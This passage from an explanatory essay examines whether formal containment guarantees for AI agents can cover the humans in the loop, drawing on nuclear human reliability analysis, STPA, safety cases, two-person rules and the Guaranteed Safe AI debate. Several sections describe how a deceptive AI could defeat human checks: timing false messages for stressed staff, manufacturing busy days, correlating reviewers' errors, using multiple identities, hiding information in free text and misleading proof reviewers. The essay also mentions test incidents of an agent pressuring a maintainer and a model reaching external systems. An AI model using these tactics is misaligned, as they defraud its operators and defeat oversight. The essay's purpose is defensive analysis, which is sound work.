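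To satisfy the theorem's assumptions, BoMAI has to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI "wildly intractable" and compare it to minimax, which chooses a move by considering every possible continuation of a game. Minimax is hopeless for playing Go, but researchers had to understand it before they could build the superhuman program AlphaZero. Cohen and colleagues hope that BoMAI's safety features will similarly carry over to a tractable general AI.

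Planning takes a lot of computation even without the simulation. BoMAI evaluates every possible sequence of messages in an episode, and with only two options at each of forty steps, there are about a trillion sequences. The commenter who was apparently Christiano doubted that the result would be any smarter than a group of people large enough to check that many sequences. Cohen answered that a practical version would use a better search method, and that someone would have to examine whether each shortcut broke the safety property. Until someone does, the theorem doesn't cover any system a company could install.

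The company could still copy one part of the design by training its purchasing agent only on ratings that staff give before they act on a message. Training would then never reward the agent for a payment's results. The agent might learn other aims anyway, since an ordinary neural network lacks BoMAI's prior and isn't covered by its theorem. The company would also give up its best evidence of whether the advice was good, because staff would have to rate each message before they knew whether the invoice was genuine.

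## What assurance do other safety fields give for systems that include people?

Nuclear plants, airlines and high-containment laboratories rely on people whose behavior nobody can guarantee. Their safety engineers estimate how often an operator will make a mistake, design the system to survive most mistakes, and explain why they think the remaining risk is acceptable.

### A number for each step

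Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to make errors that affect a system's safety. Nuclear analysts have most often used THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories developed. Bell and Swain (1983) explain how to apply it in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, treating human actions "as components in system operation". The purchasing company would like to treat its clerk's actions the same way.

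The analyst visits the plant and has an operator talk him through the task until he could almost do it himself. He breaks the task into small steps and lists the likely errors at each one, such as forgetting the step, misreading a gauge or choosing the wrong switch. He looks up a probability for each error in a table and adjusts it for conditions such as stress or poor labels. If one error makes another more likely, he adjusts again. He then combines the probabilities and, where the result matters, allows for the chance that somebody will notice and correct an error.

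In Bell and Swain's example, a reactor is losing cooling water. A worker has to leave the control room and deal with valves on three lower levels of the plant. The job fails if anyone makes one of four omissions:

| Omission | Probability from the table | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| The control room operator forgets to order the work | 1% | 2% |
| The worker forgets to check a valve in the stairwell | 1% | 4% |
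| The worker forgets the valves in and around the pump rooms | 1% | 4% |
| The worker forgets to seal off the rooms | 1% | 4% |

Bell and Swain doubled all four figures because an emergency is stressful. They doubled the worker's three figures again because he has to wear hot, uncomfortable protective clothing. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of at least one is

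$$1-0.98\times0.96^3 \approx 13\%.$$

With the unadjusted figures, it would be about 4%. Most of the risk in this example therefore comes from the conditions people work in.

The figures in the tables are rough. In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for US nuclear regulators, Kelly and Boring (2009) trace them to reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing, supplemented by expert estimates. Kelly and Boring put ordinary human performance at one error in 100 to 1,000 attempts, and exceptionally good performance at one in 10,000 to 100,000. They also warn that regulators may be tempted to ask for lower error rates than people can achieve. The purchasing company assumes that its clerk breaks her contract once in a thousand messages, which is already at the better end of the ordinary range.

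Swain and Guttmann (1980) claimed only that the numbers in their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* were adequate for comparing different equipment and procedures within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. The company could use such numbers to decide whether a written checklist would help the clerk remember her telephone calls, but they would be much weaker support for promising its shareholders a particular annual risk of fraud.

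### When one mistake makes another more likely

Like the purchasing company's two auditors, two operators in a plant may make the same mistakes. THERP deals with this by assigning one of five levels of dependence. Let $k$ be the chance that the second person errs when the two are independent, and $a$ the degree of dependence between them. In the general form that Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, give for the five equations,

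$$\Pr(\text{second error}\mid\text{first error}) = a+(1-a)k.$$

Suppose the clerk and a colleague would each miss 1% of false notices if they worked independently:

| Dependence | $a$ | Chance the colleague misses what the clerk missed | Chance both miss a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 1/20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | 1/2 | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
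| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Bell and Swain assumed high dependence between two operators working in the same control room. At that level of dependence, the second operator only halves the number of errors that get through.

According to Yang and Park, nobody documented a technical basis for these values of $a$. The handbook recommended revising them when better data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park have started to estimate $a$ by watching students operate a simplified reactor simulator. Their estimates for the eight pairs of actions they list range from about 20% to 100%. One of the 100% estimates is based on a single student, who got both actions wrong. In every listed pair, at least one student got both actions wrong, so the range may be too high. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary.

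Multiplying many small probabilities can give an implausibly small result, even after allowing for dependence between the errors. Some analysts therefore set a minimum for the combined probability of several human errors. The purchasing company could do the same for any sequence of human checks, however many signatures it collects.

### What accident records count as human error

Kelly and Boring cite estimates from 1994 that human error contributes to 90% of accidents at sea, 80–90% in the chemical industry, 60–87% in the airline industry and 65% in commercial nuclear power. These shares don't measure how often people fail. If engineers make a plant's machines more reliable, the human share of its accidents rises even if people fail no more often than before.

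"Human error" is also a broad category. Kelly and Boring report the problems that 40 special inspection teams found at American nuclear plants. Management and organisation appeared in 83% of cases, written procedures in 65%, and issues with individuals in only 38%. Many of the errors were present long before an operator acted. In the fraud that began with a false telephone number, the clerk was the last person to act, but whoever wrote her procedure made the mistake of not protecting the file.

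### Safety as a problem of control

Adding up error rates works poorly for accidents in which everyone follows the procedure. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) for such cases. She treats safety as a problem of enforcing constraints. Regulators constrain companies, managers constrain operators, and operators and software constrain machines. Each needs feedback from the level below. Each also acts on a model of what it controls, and an accident can follow when that model is wrong, even if no part has broken.

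STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method based on this view. Analysts first agree on which losses to prevent and which conditions could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls whom and what feedback each controller gets. For each control action, they look for circumstances in which it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, take it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they work out what could cause those circumstances.

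At the purchasing company, one control action is when the clerk changes the bank account on file for a supplier. This is dangerous if the supplier hasn't changed banks. She might still do it because the agent told her that the supplier had, and she believed it. The diagram therefore needs an arrow from the agent to the clerk's beliefs, which is the route that the proof about the software leaves out. The analysts could give her or the bank a second source of information that the agent can't influence. They would also find that refusing every change is dangerous, because an honest supplier that had changed banks would go unpaid.

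The diagram also extends upwards to the manager who decides how many invoices the clerk handles in a day, and to the developer who sends the company a new version of the model. A contract for the clerk alone would not cover either of them.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to frontier AI. He notes that the leading AI companies publish safety frameworks but do not describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards. An existing sketch of a safety argument describes a company trying to keep control of an AI agent that may be working against it, and Mylius used this scenario to derive a list of unsafe control actions. He found that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. He proposes using it alongside capability thresholds, model evaluations and emergency procedures, and to check what they cover.

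*From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes an earlier adaptation of STPA, with guidance for handling AI's opacity, uncertain capabilities and complex outputs, which complicate the analysis. It identified possible sources of harm in how people develop and run a system.

Finding more causes is useful, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. STPA also gives no probability of an accident. It produces a set of constraints that somebody has to enforce, and for the clerk that again means choosing between relying on her contract and reducing her powers.

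### Workers inside the containment

Biologists who study the most dangerous viruses work in sealed rooms with filtered exhaust air, wearing suits with their own air supply. Safety also depends on the biologists decontaminating themselves properly on the way out and reporting any torn glove or fever. Biosafety rules therefore cover training, working practices and medical checks as well as the building. The workers are part of the containment system, but an infected worker can also carry a virus home. BoMAI's operator is in a similar position when he leaves his sealed room with an idea.

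In 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention prepared anthrax bacteria with a method that did not reliably kill them. They believed the samples were safe and sent them to laboratories with less protection. Dozens of workers may have been exposed, although nobody fell ill. Containment failed even though the building worked as intended, because the people in charge of an approved route out were mistaken about what they were sending. A harmful message can reach the clerk in the same way if an auditor approves it.

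A biologist can hold a treated sample until she has checked that nothing grows from it, but the purchasing auditor has no comparable test for a paragraph, because its effect depends on who reads it and what he does next. An AI could also learn which member of staff is careless and write to her, which bacteria can't do.

### The safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose them in structured form, build them from claims, evidence and the arguments that connect the two. A safety case gives outsiders something specific to challenge and helps whoever decides whether the system may operate.

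The purchasing company's main claim might be that the agent is acceptably safe for correspondence with these twelve suppliers. It could divide this into smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

- The agent's software cannot issue a payment. The evidence is the proof, together with an inspection of the network connections.
- The clerk's login cannot send more than £20,000 in a day. The evidence is the bank's settings and a test of the limit.
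- The clerk rarely changes an account without telephoning the supplier. The evidence is a series of tests with deceptive messages.
- Somebody will stop the agent soon after a fraud. The evidence is a record of practice drills.

The proof supports only the first claim. The safety case makes it easy for a manager to see that the third is much weaker, so he can spend money on the bank's controls instead of a second proof about the software. The argument applies only to the stated use, so the company has to make the case again if it installs another model or lets the agent write to customers.

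To call a system "acceptably safe", the company has to say how much fraud it will tolerate. A containment guarantee rules out an effect altogether, whereas a safety case can allow one bad payment in ten years if the loss would be small and the company could recover from it. A safety case can therefore cover people, since nobody has to claim that the clerk is infallible. But the company usually writes its own safety case and wants to use the agent, so it has a reason to judge weak evidence generously.

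Safety cases also discourage engineers from assessing software alone. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. They say that one cause of failure in complex systems is drawing the boundary too narrowly around the equipment, or in AI around the algorithm. For the purchasing company, this would mean assessing its whole process for paying suppliers.

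AI companies' containment measures often concern the software. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was tightening sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing. These measures limit what a model's programs can reach. A safety case based on them would also need claims about the staff who can change the permissions, the staff who read what the model writes, and any outsiders the model can contact.

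### Errors that somebody is trying to cause

Bell and Swain leave sabotage out of their analysis and assume that everyone at the plant acts in what they believe to be its best interests. The clerk meets this assumption even when she pays a fraudster, but the agent may not. It may choose what it tells her to suit her weaknesses, which even a badly placed or hard-to-read gauge in a control room can't do.

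One thing an AI can choose is its moment. Under moderately high stress, Bell and Swain multiply some error probabilities by five. Suppose the clerk skips the telephone call 1% of the time on ordinary days and 5% of the time on hectic ones, and that one day in twenty is hectic. Her average is

$$0.95\times1\%+0.05\times5\%=1.2\%.$$

An agent that saves its false message for a hectic day faces a clerk who fails 5% of the time, about four times her average rate. It may not have to wait, because it can make a day hectic by sending her many genuine queries.

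An AI can also make two people's mistakes more dependent than the analyst judged. He might rate the dependence between the clerk and her colleague as low because they work in different offices and use different records. If the AI then tells both of them the same story, their mistakes have a common cause that wasn't there when he made his assessment. In the table above, a joint failure is more than eight times as likely with high dependence as with low dependence.

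The standard analysis is weakest on the errors a deceiver would try to cause. Bell and Swain say that most of their figures are for rule-following, and that there is relatively little information about errors of interpretation or decision. They also seldom consider actions outside the written procedure. Omitting such actions is reasonable when they are rare accidents, but a persuader can pick one, such as reading out a supplier's account details over the telephone, and give someone a good reason to do it.

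The clerk's accidental error rate is still useful as a lower limit on the failure rate a capable deceiver could cause, because the deceiver could simply send her the usual mixture of messages. If she skips 1% of her calls when nobody is trying to fool her, the company can't justify claiming a rate of 0.1% when an AI is trying to. But the accidental rate gives no upper limit, which a guarantee-like claim needs.

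### Two people for one decision

Security specialists are used to opponents who choose when to act and what to say. Banks and armies have long expected people to bribe, threaten or deceive their staff. One of their standard defences is the two-person rule, which stops anyone from carrying out a dangerous action alone. American rules for handling nuclear weapons, for instance, require two authorised people, each able to recognise when the other does something incorrect or unauthorised.

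Under this rule, if an action needs $t+1$ approvals and an attacker can win over at most $t$ of the people who could approve it, the attacker cannot get the action approved. This holds without anyone having to identify which of those people are trustworthy. Like the clerk's contract, this is an assume-guarantee claim, but it assumes a limit on how many people fail, and it still holds if any one of them fails.

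Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how hard it is to win over a second person. A human spy who approaches another officer takes a serious risk, because that officer may report him. The same risk can restrain an AI if the company stops it as soon as anyone raises a suspicion. But an AI can write to both people with almost no effort and present itself differently to each. The agent that pressured an open-source maintainer in the UK AI Security Institute's tests invented several identities to do it.

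A two-person rule designed for traitors may also be the wrong one for deception. Two people can catch a traitor more easily if they work side by side and watch each other, but they then see the same false evidence. Bell and Swain assumed high dependence for a similar arrangement. To catch a deceiver, the company should keep them apart and give them different evidence, as with two auditors. The clerk's colleague should also ignore the clerk's account of the matter. She then has a good chance of noticing the fraud, although she is less likely to notice if the clerk turns dishonest.

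Security planners also state how strong an opponent they are preparing for. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the nuclear industry's "design basis", which sets out the worst environmental challenges a plant must withstand, and note that the financial sector uses "design basis threats" in a similar way. The purchasing company could define its design basis threat as an agent that sends 200 messages a year to thirteen people and is as persuasive as the best model available today. It could then hire testers to attack its procedures with that model, and claim protection only against threats up to that level.

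Such a claim states its scope accurately, but it may not hold for long. Fraudsters also learn new tricks, but a company can replace its AI model in an afternoon, and the new model could be a stronger opponent than any its staff have faced.

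## What do sceptics say about formal claims that stop at the software edge, and what is the reply?

The purchasing company can install a new AI model and keep the proof about its software, because the proof assumes nothing about the model. But the proof covers only what leaves the company's server. Sceptics think this leaves out most of the harm people care about, and that extending the proof to cover it would require a model of the world, including the clerk.

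### Guaranteed Safe AI

One proposal for going further is Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A co-author summarises and defends it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Under this proposal, a powerful AI doesn't act on the world directly. Its outputs first go through a system with three parts:

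- A world model predicts what would happen as a result of each output.
- A safety specification states what must not happen.
- A verifier checks, relative to the world model, that the output meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

Dalrymple also started a £59 million research programme on this idea at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, explains why he wanted a world model. A specification that mentions only an AI's inputs and outputs can express some useful properties, but not any physical kind of safety. He gives the example of limiting the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. If $H_1$ means that the person comes to harm when the AI acts and $H_0$ that she comes to harm when it doesn't, the specification requires roughly

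$$\Pr(H_1 \text{ and not } H_0) \le p.$$

For the purchasing company, this would leave out payments that the clerk would have sent to the wrong account anyway. It is also stricter than comparing totals. Suppose she would make ten bad payments a year without the agent and six with it, but two of the six would otherwise have been correct. The agent has reduced the company's losses, but those two payments still count against it. To estimate the number of such payments, the company has to predict what she would do with and without the agent's messages.

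### Is the world too complicated to model?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes at length, argues that proofs of this kind apply only to simplified and uncertain representations of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, whose engineers could guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, though nobody proved that the spacecraft would land safely on Mars. He adds that a proof about the world would need detailed data about the world's initial state.

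Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the program that implements it, and reality each cause substantial difficulty. In his view, a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

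Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, started with a mathematical argument. Let a history $h$ be a record of everything an agent has done and observed, and let $G$ be the set of good histories. If $P(h)$ is the action the agent takes after history $h$, the agent is good when

$$h\,P(h)\,x \in G \quad \text{for every } h \in G \text{ and every next observation } x.$$

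Jilk assumes that some histories are bad and that the agent always has a good action available, so some agents pass this test and others fail. Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, then implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every agent whether it passes.

This matters less than it seems to, because engineers can design a program that is easy to verify and don't have to verify every possible one. Jilk himself describes a "deontological governor", a program that checks each action an agent proposes and allows only those that obey the rules. He thinks engineers could build and verify one fairly easily if the rules were computable, and that it would keep working as the agent learned. His governor is a mediator, and Moon and Varshney's proof about PocketFlow covers something similar.

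The actions also have to be simple enough for the governor to judge. If the purchasing agent could write and install new programs, the governor would have to decide whether each one would obey the rules, and no algorithm can do that for every possible program. Jilk suggests requiring every new agent to use the same governor, though this limits the kinds of agent the purchasing agent can create.

Jilk's other argument is much harder to answer. Rules about actions make people safe only if someone has worked out which actions lead to good outcomes. For an agent that deals with people, working that out requires psychological and sociological models, which he considers far less successful than the models of physics.

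### Models that err on the safe side

The defence of Guaranteed Safe AI relies on models that are deliberately cautious. An engineer may not be able to predict a machine's exact temperature, but she may be able to show that it will stay below 50 degrees. If $T$ is the set of things that can really happen, $M$ the set of things the model allows, and $X$ the excluded outcomes, then

$$T \subseteq M \ \text{ and } \ M \cap X = \varnothing \quad \text{imply} \quad T \cap X = \varnothing.$$

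The model can be vague and include many things that never happen, as long as it also includes everything that does. It also doesn't need complete data about the starting state, because it can allow for every state the data don't rule out.

One of the two examples in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The simulation represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most human players. Nobody has proved how far the springs can differ from real rubber, so this is evidence that a rough model can produce good play, but not that it can support a guarantee.

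The other example is a DNA synthesis machine, which Dickson thinks nobody could prove safe, because predicting how dangerous a virus is would mean simulating a whole human body. The reply is that it would be enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell by interacting with proteins on the cell's surface. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies, but it would err on the side of safety.

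Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed such machines, and Hatfield-Dodds estimated in response that it would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and the calculations require quantum chemistry. A cautious model avoids some of this work, but it is sound only if a virus can't infect anyone by a route the model leaves out.

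Engineers can model a person safely by assuming that she may do anything in her power. For the clerk, that model allows too much to show that she won't pay a fraudster, and to tighten it, the company needs to know how she will respond to messages that nobody has written yet.

The defenders also propose watching the system while it runs. If events stop matching the world model, a simpler backup controller takes over. The verifier then only has to prove that for the next few steps the system will stay in a state from which the backup can recover, rather than that the main controller is always safe.

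A five-day hold on payments to new accounts could help the purchasing company. It could then recover from a false message, and even from a mistaken payment order, provided someone notices within five days. But if the clerk reads a supplier's confidential prices to a fraudster over the telephone, restoring a backup won't undo the disclosure.

### The uses that the defenders rule out

Dickson says that no one should expect chatbots to come with proofs that they will never misinform people. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, accepts that it is unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. The approach also fits badly wherever the outcome depends on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers makes their combined behaviour predictable.

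For example, if a million customers each independently have a 10% chance of ordering this week, a supplier can expect 100,000 orders, and the total will usually be within about 600 of that. The supplier can plan its stock without knowing why each customer buys. But a single clerk's mistakes can't be averaged out over a large group. The average also becomes less reliable if an AI can write to all the customers at once, because one persuasive message could change many of their decisions together.

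Dalrymple's original criteria for early applications are similar. Scientists should already understand the subject in principle, and small differences in starting conditions shouldn't make the result unpredictable. His examples include balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains and planning clinical trials. He also lists "complex business processes", which could include paying suppliers but probably not writing to them.

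People are also the reason for keeping the AI behind a verifier. An AI that can model and exploit human psychology may be unsafe to talk to, so the proposal tries to get useful work out of it without allowing open conversation.

One way to limit what an AI can convey through its choice of output is to ask only questions with a single correct answer. If the verifier proves that the AI's answer is correct and that no other answer would be, the AI can choose only whether to answer, so its output carries at most one bit, however long it is. Suppose the company asks for a list of all unpaid invoices in order of date, with ties settled by invoice number. Only one list is correct, so the AI can't hide a message in it. By contrast, a letter to a supplier about a late delivery has no single correct wording. The defenders would allow a looser limit on the number of bits in the AI's choice among acceptable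 answers, but for free text that number soon gets large.

### Can anyone specify harm completely?

Suppose the company did have a perfect model of its clerk. It would still have to say which of her actions counted as harm. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no specification of a concept like harm can be complete. Let the random variable $O$ be the truth about whether something is harmful and $I$ what the specification implies about it. The entropy $H(O)$ measures how uncertain the truth is before anyone consults the specification, and the mutual information $I(O;I)$ measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's result is that, for an ambiguous or context-dependent concept,

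$$I(O;I) < H(O).$$

For example, if half of all messages were harmful and the specification classified 90% of each kind correctly, $H(O)$ would be one bit and the specification would supply only about 0.53 bits. Young suggests measuring how good a specification is by the ratio between the two.

The inequality adds less to the argument than it may seem to. Information theory alone gives only $I(O;I) \le H(O)$, and the two sides are equal when the specification settles every case. To rule out equality, Young must also assume that concepts like harm are external to the specification and that it can't fully determine them. This is plausible, but anyone who believes a complete definition of harm is possible would reject it.

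Ordinary examples are at least as persuasive. Jilk considers a machine with the rule "never kill a human". Its designers could start listing weapons and poisons, but they would never finish. If they instead forbade it to cause a death, they would have to define "cause". The purchasing company would have the same problem with a rule against causing fraud, because it would have to decide whether the agent or the clerk caused the payment.

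Human contracts have similar gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a badly specified AI with an employee whose contract can't cover every possible situation. People fill the gaps with the help of norms and institutions outside the contract. The clerk knows without a written rule that she shouldn't pay an invoice that is obviously a joke, but the mediator has only the rules that the engineers gave it.

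Engineers can revise a specification when they find a gap. *The Specification Trap* (2025) accepts that specifications are useful and says the problem lies with closed ones, which nobody can change. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends using narrow AI systems to look for surprising cases and keeping a record of each revision. This should produce better specifications, but the proof covers only the current one, so a fraudster can still succeed by exploiting a single gap that nobody has found yet.

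The better reply is that engineers don't have to specify harm. They can divide a system's possible states into those it should reach and those it must avoid, and make the second group larger than necessary. The rule "The software sends no payment instruction to the bank" is complete because the bank's interface defines what a payment instruction is, so the mediator can recognise every one.

Young reaches a similar conclusion and recommends physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach. A circuit breaker responds to the current, so the software cannot use persuasion to stop it from tripping. For the purchasing company, the nearest equivalent is a payment limit at the bank, but an email has no speed or force that a device could limit.

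Whether a narrow property is complete also depends on its purpose. Suppose the agent writes to a supplier, "We accept your quote for 5,000 units." It has sent no payment instruction, but the company may now legally owe the supplier the money. The property is complete if the company wants to keep the software from using the bank account, but not if it wants to keep the agent from spending the company's money. The engineers could add a rule that no supplier may treat the agent's emails as binding, but the mediator can't enforce that rule because it is a term in a contract with people.

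### When a true theorem misleads

A true theorem can still leave people with a false belief about safety. In a 2019 paper about fairness in machine learning, Selbst and colleagues described a general form of this mistake, which they called the framing trap: failing to model the whole system in which people want a property such as fairness to hold. For example, a program that predicts which defendants will reoffend might treat two groups equally, while judges follow its advice more often for one group than the other.

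Jilk gives an extreme example. Suppose an AI contains a small component that decides whether its next action will be good or bad. The developers write the component so that it always chooses "good", and they easily prove that it does. The AI now has provably good intentions, but the rest of the system determines what it actually does. Jilk thinks proofs get easier when engineers draw the boundary so that the hard part falls outside it. He wants people to stop using words such as "guarantee", "ensure" and "prove" about the safety of general AI.

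The purchasing company could lose money this way. Suppose that each year it faces a 1% chance of fraud through a fault in the software and an independent 4% chance through the clerk, or about 5% in total. The proof removes the first risk, which leaves 4%. But if a manager hears that the agent is "proven safe" and stops the telephone calls to suppliers, the risk through the clerk might rise to 10%. The company would then be worse off than without the proof, even though the proof is correct.

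This is a good reason to describe the proof carefully, as Moon and Varshney do, but not to do without it. A proof that the software can't issue a payment covers faults that nobody has thought of, so the company can concentrate on the clerk and the suppliers. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) cites HACMS, an American military research programme, as evidence that narrow guarantees work in practice. The programme's formally verified components, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. A pilot could still have crashed the helicopter, but it was worth removing a way for attackers to take control of it.

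The agent incidents of 2026 also support this reply, since most of the break-ins didn't require persuading anyone. But some began with a misconfigured network, and a proof that assumes effect exclusivity wouldn't have prevented those. Hatfield-Dodds's position seems about right. He likes formal verification and wants it in a mixed portfolio of safety research, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it.

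### What ARIA meant by sociotechnical integration

ARIA's programme included a strand of research called "sociotechnical integration". Dalrymple wanted it to help groups of people decide which risks were acceptable, what the safety specifications should say, and whether to deploy a system at all. People would therefore choose what the verifier checked. Despite its name, the strand was not meant to bring operators and users inside the guarantee, and it did not aim to predict how anyone would react to the AI's messages.

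ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered two to six teams a total of £3.4 million for up to 18 months. One suggested topic was "societal risk curves", which relate the number of people an accident kills to how often accidents of that size happen. Nuclear and aviation regulators use these curves to decide how much risk to accept. Another suggested topic was bargaining between groups whose goals conflict. ARIA planned to spend a further £1 million on studying how the finished systems would affect society, and expected to open a call for that work around late 2026.

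ARIA funded six teams in this strand. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists projects on AI that follows the law, better formal models of society, governance of AI research organisations, verification that protects privacy, ways of combining people's safety preferences, and public deliberation about specifications. Judging by their titles, none is mainly about whether someone like the clerk will keep to a procedure when an AI tries to influence her.

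The programme around these teams then changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that Dalrymple cancelled a planned machine-learning project because he expected ordinary AI models to soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for modelling and proof.

In 2026 ARIA also redirected the applications of its Safeguarded AI programme towards cybersecurity. It had hoped to show that putting a verifier between powerful AI and the world would be much less risky than deploying the AI through a general-purpose chat interface. According to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. By then the public could already talk to such systems directly.

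Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, kept the sociotechnical strand in the new plan of May 2026. The strand covers how to find out and combine people's preferences, whether institutions can govern the new tools, and how one organisation can trust another's proof. Dickson had raised part of this last problem, asking how anyone could know that the machine in front of them was the one the proof described. Defenders propose tying the proof to the machine cryptographically, which works only if people can also trust the hardware.

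Under the new plan, AI agents will write most of the proofs and a small program can check them, but people still have to review the specifications and assumptions behind them. Ammann expects trust to concentrate there as the proofs get larger. The reviewers will be reading material that an AI helped to write, including explanations of why an assumption is reasonable. If the AI persuades a reviewer to accept a false assumption, a proof based on it can still pass a perfect checker. The programme may therefore face a version of the clerk's problem in its own process for making guarantees. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends using narrow AI systems and keeping every model open to human audit for this reason, but those audits still depend on the auditor's judgement.

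### Facts, words and usefulness

Research could settle some of this dispute. Biologists could test whether a list of ways into human cells misses any viruses, and researchers could measure how much AI helps with modelling. Dickson expects it to help with proofs, but thinks the hardest work comes earlier, in choosing the model and the specification. Moon and Varshney's retrieval agent, whose accepted proof put no limit on documents, fits his view. But tools that help people find such gaps are improving, and one case is weak evidence of how often they will occur.

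Other disagreements are about the word "guarantee". Dickson says he would object less if defenders claimed only rough estimates of failure rates, but that most of them claim they can prove a rate of zero. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this a false choice and distinguishes several kinds of proof. One might show that two machines never run at the same time. Another might show that there is at most a 1% chance of a part getting too hot. A third might show only that an estimate would become correct if a computer ran for long enough, so today's estimate could still be wrong.

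People who use the word "guarantee" for all of these will argue with people who reserve it for the first, even if they agree about what each proof establishes. They could avoid much of the argument by stating the excluded effect, the probability and the assumptions every time. Jilk would probably still object, because he thinks talk of certainty draws attention away from the risks people can control.

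The remaining disagreement is about how much usefulness to give up. Dalrymple's original plan includes a simple model of when competing countries and companies would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees. He thought they might agree if the restriction lasted less than 15 years and still left them more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. They could then be giving up almost 95% of the benefits for a time. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that people will make such sacrifices. He expects machine learning to outperform hand-written software at many tasks, and points out that a user can turn a safe tool into an agent by asking it what to do next and automatically carrying out the answers. By 2026, Ammann considered a timely international agreement less likely than Dalrymple had hoped.

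The purchasing company faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose an agent that writes free text saves it £100,000 a year, while one restricted to four codes saves £20,000 and causes almost no fraud. If the company is right to expect the clerk's breaches to cost at most £4,000 a year, free text is the better choice. If her failure rate could be as high as the 4.2% from the phishing tests, the expected loss could reach £168,000, and the company might do better with the codes. Two managers who agree on these figures could still choose differently, because one might accept a small chance of a ruinous year for the extra £80,000 and the other might not.
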